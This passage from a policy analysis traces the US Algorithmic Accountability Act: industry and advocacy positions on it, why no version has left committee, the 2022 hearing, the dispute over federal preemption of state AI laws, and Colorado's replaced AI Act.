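Among systems used for critical decisions, however, the bill does little to separate risky ones from harmless ones. Suppose a landlord offers each vacant apartment to the first qualified applicant, and a program sorts the applications by time of arrival. The computed order is a basis for deciding who gets the apartment, so the program would seem to need an assessment and annual reports. The FTC's rules might allow a very short assessment, but the bill contains no general exemption for low-risk tools.

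Three years earlier, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had objected that the bill covered too little. Its *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act* (2019) argued that a law about high-risk decisions should cover all of them, whether a person or an algorithm makes them. Otherwise, it argued, the law would hold algorithms to a higher standard than people and imply that algorithms are inherently worse. This argument has some force, since a prejudiced leasing agent can do the same harm as a biased score.

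The later versions partly address it by requiring companies to record the known failures of the process that a new system replaces. There is also reason to give automated decisions extra attention because, as the business software company Workday observes in *Towards Trusted Innovation* (2023), an automated tool can make more decisions than a person, and make them faster. One bad rule in screening software can affect applicants at every building that uses it.

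In its letter, the Chamber also asked Congress to focus on a national privacy law and not to regulate AI until the Chamber's own AI commission had finished its work and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had completed a voluntary risk management framework. Richards (2022), a policy director at the Chamber, made the same case that October in testimony against a District of Columbia bill on algorithmic discrimination, and also stressed the cost to small businesses. That objection is weaker against the federal bill, because its size thresholds would exempt most small businesses.

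NIST published its framework in January 2023, before the sponsors introduced the next version of the bill. That removed one of the Chamber's reasons for waiting, but the Chamber does not appear to have published a position on the 2023 or 2025 version.

### Little public comment on the later versions

BSA does not appear to have commented on the 2025 version either. The closest evidence of its views is its August 2025 response to a California bill on automated decisions. BSA objected to vague language that could cover low-risk systems and to conflicting enforcement by different government bodies (Fox-Sowell, 2025, *BSA Calls for California Automated Decisions Safety Act to Narrow Its Scope*). It might well raise the same objections to the federal bill, which has broad definitions and lets both the FTC and state officials enforce it.

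No large AI company or other major trade group seems to have a publicly available statement for or against the bill. They aren't necessarily neutral, because companies can leave public opposition to their trade associations, and a bill with poor prospects may not seem worth a letter. The industry has the means to respond. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counted 91 AI lobbyists for the Chamber in 2025, 63 for Microsoft and 55 for Meta. Those figures cover AI policy in general, so they don't show whether anyone lobbied on this bill.

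Workday's 2023 policy paper offers the clearest view of what one affected company might accept, though it doesn't mention the bill. Workday, which sells software that employers use to manage hiring, supports impact assessments for tools used in important decisions and, like BSA, wants separate duties for developers and deployers. It opposes mandatory outside audits for now because auditors have no agreed technical or professional standards.

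That position makes assessments an alternative to audits. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Workday's model legislation for states also included assessments in place of audits. When the reporter asked how the public could hold companies accountable without independent audits, a Workday spokesperson called assessments a "tried and tested tool." EPIC, by contrast, sees assessments as a starting point and also calls for independent audits in its scorecard. So the two could support the same assessment requirement but disagree about whether Congress should go further.

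They would also disagree about which systems to cover. Workday wants the law to distinguish tools that control a decision from those that inform a person who remains in charge, and it cites New York City's hiring law as an example. But that distinction lets employers in the city decide that their tools are exempt. Under a federal law with the same limit, the landlord could argue that its screening score only advises the leasing staff, even if they refuse every applicant below the cutoff.

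## Why no version has left committee

Sponsors have introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in four successive Congresses, but no committee has held a *markup* on it. At a markup, which normally takes place before the House or Senate votes on a bill, committee members amend the bill and decide whether to send it to the full chamber. The committee's chair largely controls which bills get one.

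The counts below include each bill's chief sponsor. The count for S. 2164 comes from Legisletter, and the others come from LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019) and LegiScan's pages on the later bills.

| Bill | Introduced | Committee | Sponsors | Last recorded action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1108 | April 10, 2019 | Senate Commerce | 2 D, 0 R | Referral to committee, same day |
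| H.R. 2231 | April 10, 2019 | House Energy and Commerce | 32 D, 0 R | Referral to subcommittee, April 11, 2019 |
| S. 3572 | February 3, 2022 | Senate Commerce | 10 D, 0 R | Referral to committee, same day |
| H.R. 6580 | February 3, 2022 | House Energy and Commerce | 40 D, 0 R | Referral to subcommittee, February 4, 2022 |
| S. 2892 | September 21, 2023 | Senate Commerce | 12 D, 0 R | Referral to committee, same day |
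| H.R. 5628 | September 21, 2023 | House Energy and Commerce | 16 D, 0 R | Referral to subcommittee, September 22, 2023 |
| S. 2164 | June 25, 2025 | Senate Commerce | 8 D, 0 R | Referral to committee, same day |
| H.R. 5511 | September 19, 2025 | House Energy and Commerce | 31 D, 0 R | Referral to committee, same day |

None of these records shows a Republican sponsor. The 2023 counts date from August and October 2024, a few months before that Congress ended, so they could be slightly low.

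### The March 2022 hearing

The House subcommittee on consumer protection held the bill's only known committee event, a legislative hearing, on March 1, 2022, less than four weeks after the sponsors introduced H.R. 6580. At legislative hearings, members question witnesses about bills but don't vote on them.

The bill was one of five on the agenda, according to House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Hearing on "Holding Big Tech Accountable"* (2022). The Banning Surveillance Advertising Act would have prohibited most targeted advertising, and the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act would have created an FTC bureau to study the risks of online platforms. The other two, both from Republicans, concerned how police deal with online crime.

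Two of the four witnesses came from groups that had endorsed the bill: Laurel Lehman of Consumer Reports and Mutale Nkonde, chief executive of AI for the People. The others were Katie McInnis of DuckDuckGo, a search engine company, and Mike Duffey of the Florida Department of Law Enforcement. EPIC did not testify.

Nkonde urged Congress to pass the bill, and S&P Global (2022) reported that it "got a lot of attention." Representative Robin Kelly, a Democrat who later cosponsored the 2023 and 2025 versions, said that artificial intelligence was increasingly making real decisions using data collected online. The bill relies heavily on the FTC, which Lehman noted was smaller than it had once been. Lehman argued that a "fully empowered" FTC could protect people better.

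But other subjects took up much of the hearing. Russia had invaded Ukraine five days earlier, and members of both parties opened by condemning Russian disinformation online. All four witnesses also called for a comprehensive privacy law, which was not on the agenda. Maréchal (2022) reports in *Lawmakers are talking the talk on Big Tech accountability* that Republicans put most of their questions to Duffey. Neither account describes a Republican argument against the Algorithmic Accountability Act in particular.

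Maréchal, who worked on policy at the advocacy group Ranking Digital Rights, supported the bill but thought it left a large gap, since government agencies and nonprofits would be exempt because the FTC has no jurisdiction over them. Maréchal took some comfort in private companies building many of the tools these bodies use, but that only partly closes the gap. A small vendor that sold tenant-screening software only to public housing authorities would not be covered either, because none of its customers would be a covered entity.

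The subcommittee's chair, Jan Schakowsky, told reporters afterwards that she hoped for a vote that spring and expected the parties to agree. Maréchal also expected at least some of the Democratic bills to leave committee, but doubted that the leaders of either party were serious about passing them. The committee never marked up H.R. 6580. The last action LegiScan lists is the referral to the subcommittee, which came before the hearing. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2023.

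### Why the bill stalled

The bill's lack of Republican sponsors may explain why it has not left committee in recent years. Republicans took control of the House in January 2023 and of the Senate in January 2025, so their chairs now decide what both committees consider. A bill with no Republican support would probably struggle to get on the schedule.

But this can't explain the earlier failures. Democrats ran the House committee from 2019 through 2022 and the Senate committee from 2021 through 2024. They could have scheduled a markup in at least one chamber during each of the first three Congresses, and in both during 2021 and 2022.

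The bill may have stalled partly because few Democrats on the committees treated it as a priority. By mid-2026, only two of the 13 Democrats on the Senate committee had cosponsored S. 2164, according to Legisletter, and only five of the 24 Democrats on the House committee had cosponsored H.R. 5511. Wyden, the chief Senate sponsor, doesn't sit on the Commerce Committee, although Clarke does sit on the House committee. Cosponsorship is only a rough guide to members' priorities, since they can vote for a bill without cosponsoring it and have little reason to cosponsor one that the chair is unlikely to schedule.

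Competition from a broader bill probably mattered more in 2022. That June, leaders of both parties on the House committee introduced the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a general privacy law. It overlapped with the Algorithmic Accountability Act because it would have required large holders of personal data to assess algorithms that posed a consequential risk of harm and send the results to the FTC every year. The committee approved it 53 to 2 in July, but it never reached a vote of the full House.

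No committee document says that the privacy bill displaced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, but this inference fits the evidence well. A chair who wanted algorithm assessments could get them through a bill that Republicans already supported, without spending time on a separate one. The lopsided vote also suggests that many Republicans on the committee could accept assessments as part of a larger bargain that included *preemption*, the overriding of state law by federal law. The privacy bill would have preempted many state privacy laws, while the Algorithmic Accountability Act does not offer preemption in return for assessments.

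Business opposition is also documented, but its effect isn't. The Chamber of Commerce's letter for the hearing, which Bradley (2022) signed, recommended a privacy draft by Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the committee's senior Republican. The committee turned to privacy a few months later, but that doesn't show the letter changed anyone's plans. The witnesses who supported the Algorithmic Accountability Act had also asked for a privacy law, and members of both parties had their own reasons to want one.

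### The 2025 bills and the August 2026 markup

Neither current bill has advanced. As of August 31, 2026, LegiScan showed no action on H.R. 5511 since its referral, though the number of sponsors had grown to 31. By June, S. 2164 had gained no cosponsors in almost a year. Both bills will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

The Senate Commerce Committee did mark up technology bills in 2026, but chose different ones. The agenda for August 5, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session 24* (2026), listed five bills:

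- the SCREEN Act, on age verification for pornography websites
- the Kids Online Safety Act
- the Youth AI Privacy Act
- the CHATBOT Act
- the Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act

S. 2164 was not among these bills. The committee advanced all of them except the SCREEN Act, which won a 15–13 vote but lacked a quorum (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). So the committee was willing to regulate AI under Republican leadership, at least to protect children.

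A group of civil rights organizations objected to this focus. Their statement, The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup* (2026), called the session "a missed opportunity" and asked for protection against discrimination by AI. Its signatories included the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the National Hispanic Media Coalition, which have both endorsed versions of the Algorithmic Accountability Act. But the statement didn't mention S. 2164.

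In a poll by the Leadership Conference's technology center, 75% of people supported making companies prove that the AI they use for decisions about jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. Support was strong in both parties, which suggests that the lack of Republican sponsors doesn't reflect a similar divide among voters. But the poll asked about a stronger duty than the bill contains, since a company could find a disparity and still comply with the bill. The poll also deserves some caution because it comes from an advocacy group, and people may agree with a general principle without caring much whether Congress acts on it.

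### The dispute over state laws

Since 2025, the main argument in Congress about AI has been whether federal law should replace state law. Republicans tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill on July 1, 2025, six days after Wyden introduced S. 2164. That December, President Trump sought to override state AI laws through an executive order, in which he criticized Colorado's by name.

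Some Democrats have since considered a compromise. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan also cosponsors H.R. 5511, which would not preempt any state laws, so at least one of that bill's supporters was willing to consider preemption.

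That draft's effect on laws about automated decisions is uncertain. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes it as covering state laws "related to AI development." A law about how a developer trains a model would presumably fit that description, but a law about how a landlord uses a screening score might not.

Senate negotiators worked on a different draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on September 14 that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators would introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, Maria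 Cantwell, published her own principles for AI legislation, which included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

This dispute probably hurts the Algorithmic Accountability Act in two ways. These negotiations concentrate on powerful AI models, while the bill deals mostly with ordinary software that scores job applicants and tenants, so a deal on model safety could easily leave it out. The bill also offers little to companies that want a single national standard, since it would add federal duties and leave every state law in force.

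The sponsors could try to attract Republicans by adding a provision that preempts state laws. But EPIC's standards call for leaving stronger state laws in place, so that version might lose EPIC's endorsement. And because the bill mostly requires assessments and reports, preempting state laws that let people correct their data or ask for a human decision would leave some consumers with fewer rights than before.

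### Colorado's law

With Congress stalled, states began to impose similar duties. In May 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI. Like the federal bill, the Colorado AI Act required regular impact assessments of systems used for decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. It went further by requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and by giving people a right to appeal some adverse decisions.

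Those duties never took effect. Soon after the act passed, Governor Jared Polis and leading lawmakers promised to revise it under pressure from businesses. The legislature later delayed its start from February to June 30, 2026. In April 2026, the AI company xAI sued the state over the act, and on May 14 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's challenge delays it. In late November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date, which is also when California's rules on automated decisions take effect.

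Colorado's replacement law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It retains duties to disclose the use of automated tools and to keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. People who receive an adverse decision can correct inaccurate personal information and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, EPIC objects that the law exempts many industries likely to use these tools and that only the attorney general can enforce it.

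This history is better evidence of business influence than anything in the federal bill's record, because Colorado's leaders responded openly to companies' complaints. It also suggests that the dispute over an assessment requirement continues after the requirement passes. Companies had two years to seek changes before the Colorado act was due to take effect, and the federal bill would give them up to four.

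The dispute is now over the new law's regulations. In October 2026 the Chamber of Commerce asked Colorado to delay companies' duties until at least twelve months after the state publishes the final rules. The attorney general had said only that enforcement would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations." Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise would not bind future enforcement. EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules, and EPIC's Kara Williams testified at the public hearing.

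If Colorado's law applied to the landlord in the earlier example and the screening score materially influenced the refusal, the tenant could correct a false eviction record and might get a person to reconsider the application. But the law would not require the landlord to test each year whether the score disadvantages applicants with housing vouchers. The federal bill would require tests of that kind but give the tenant neither right.
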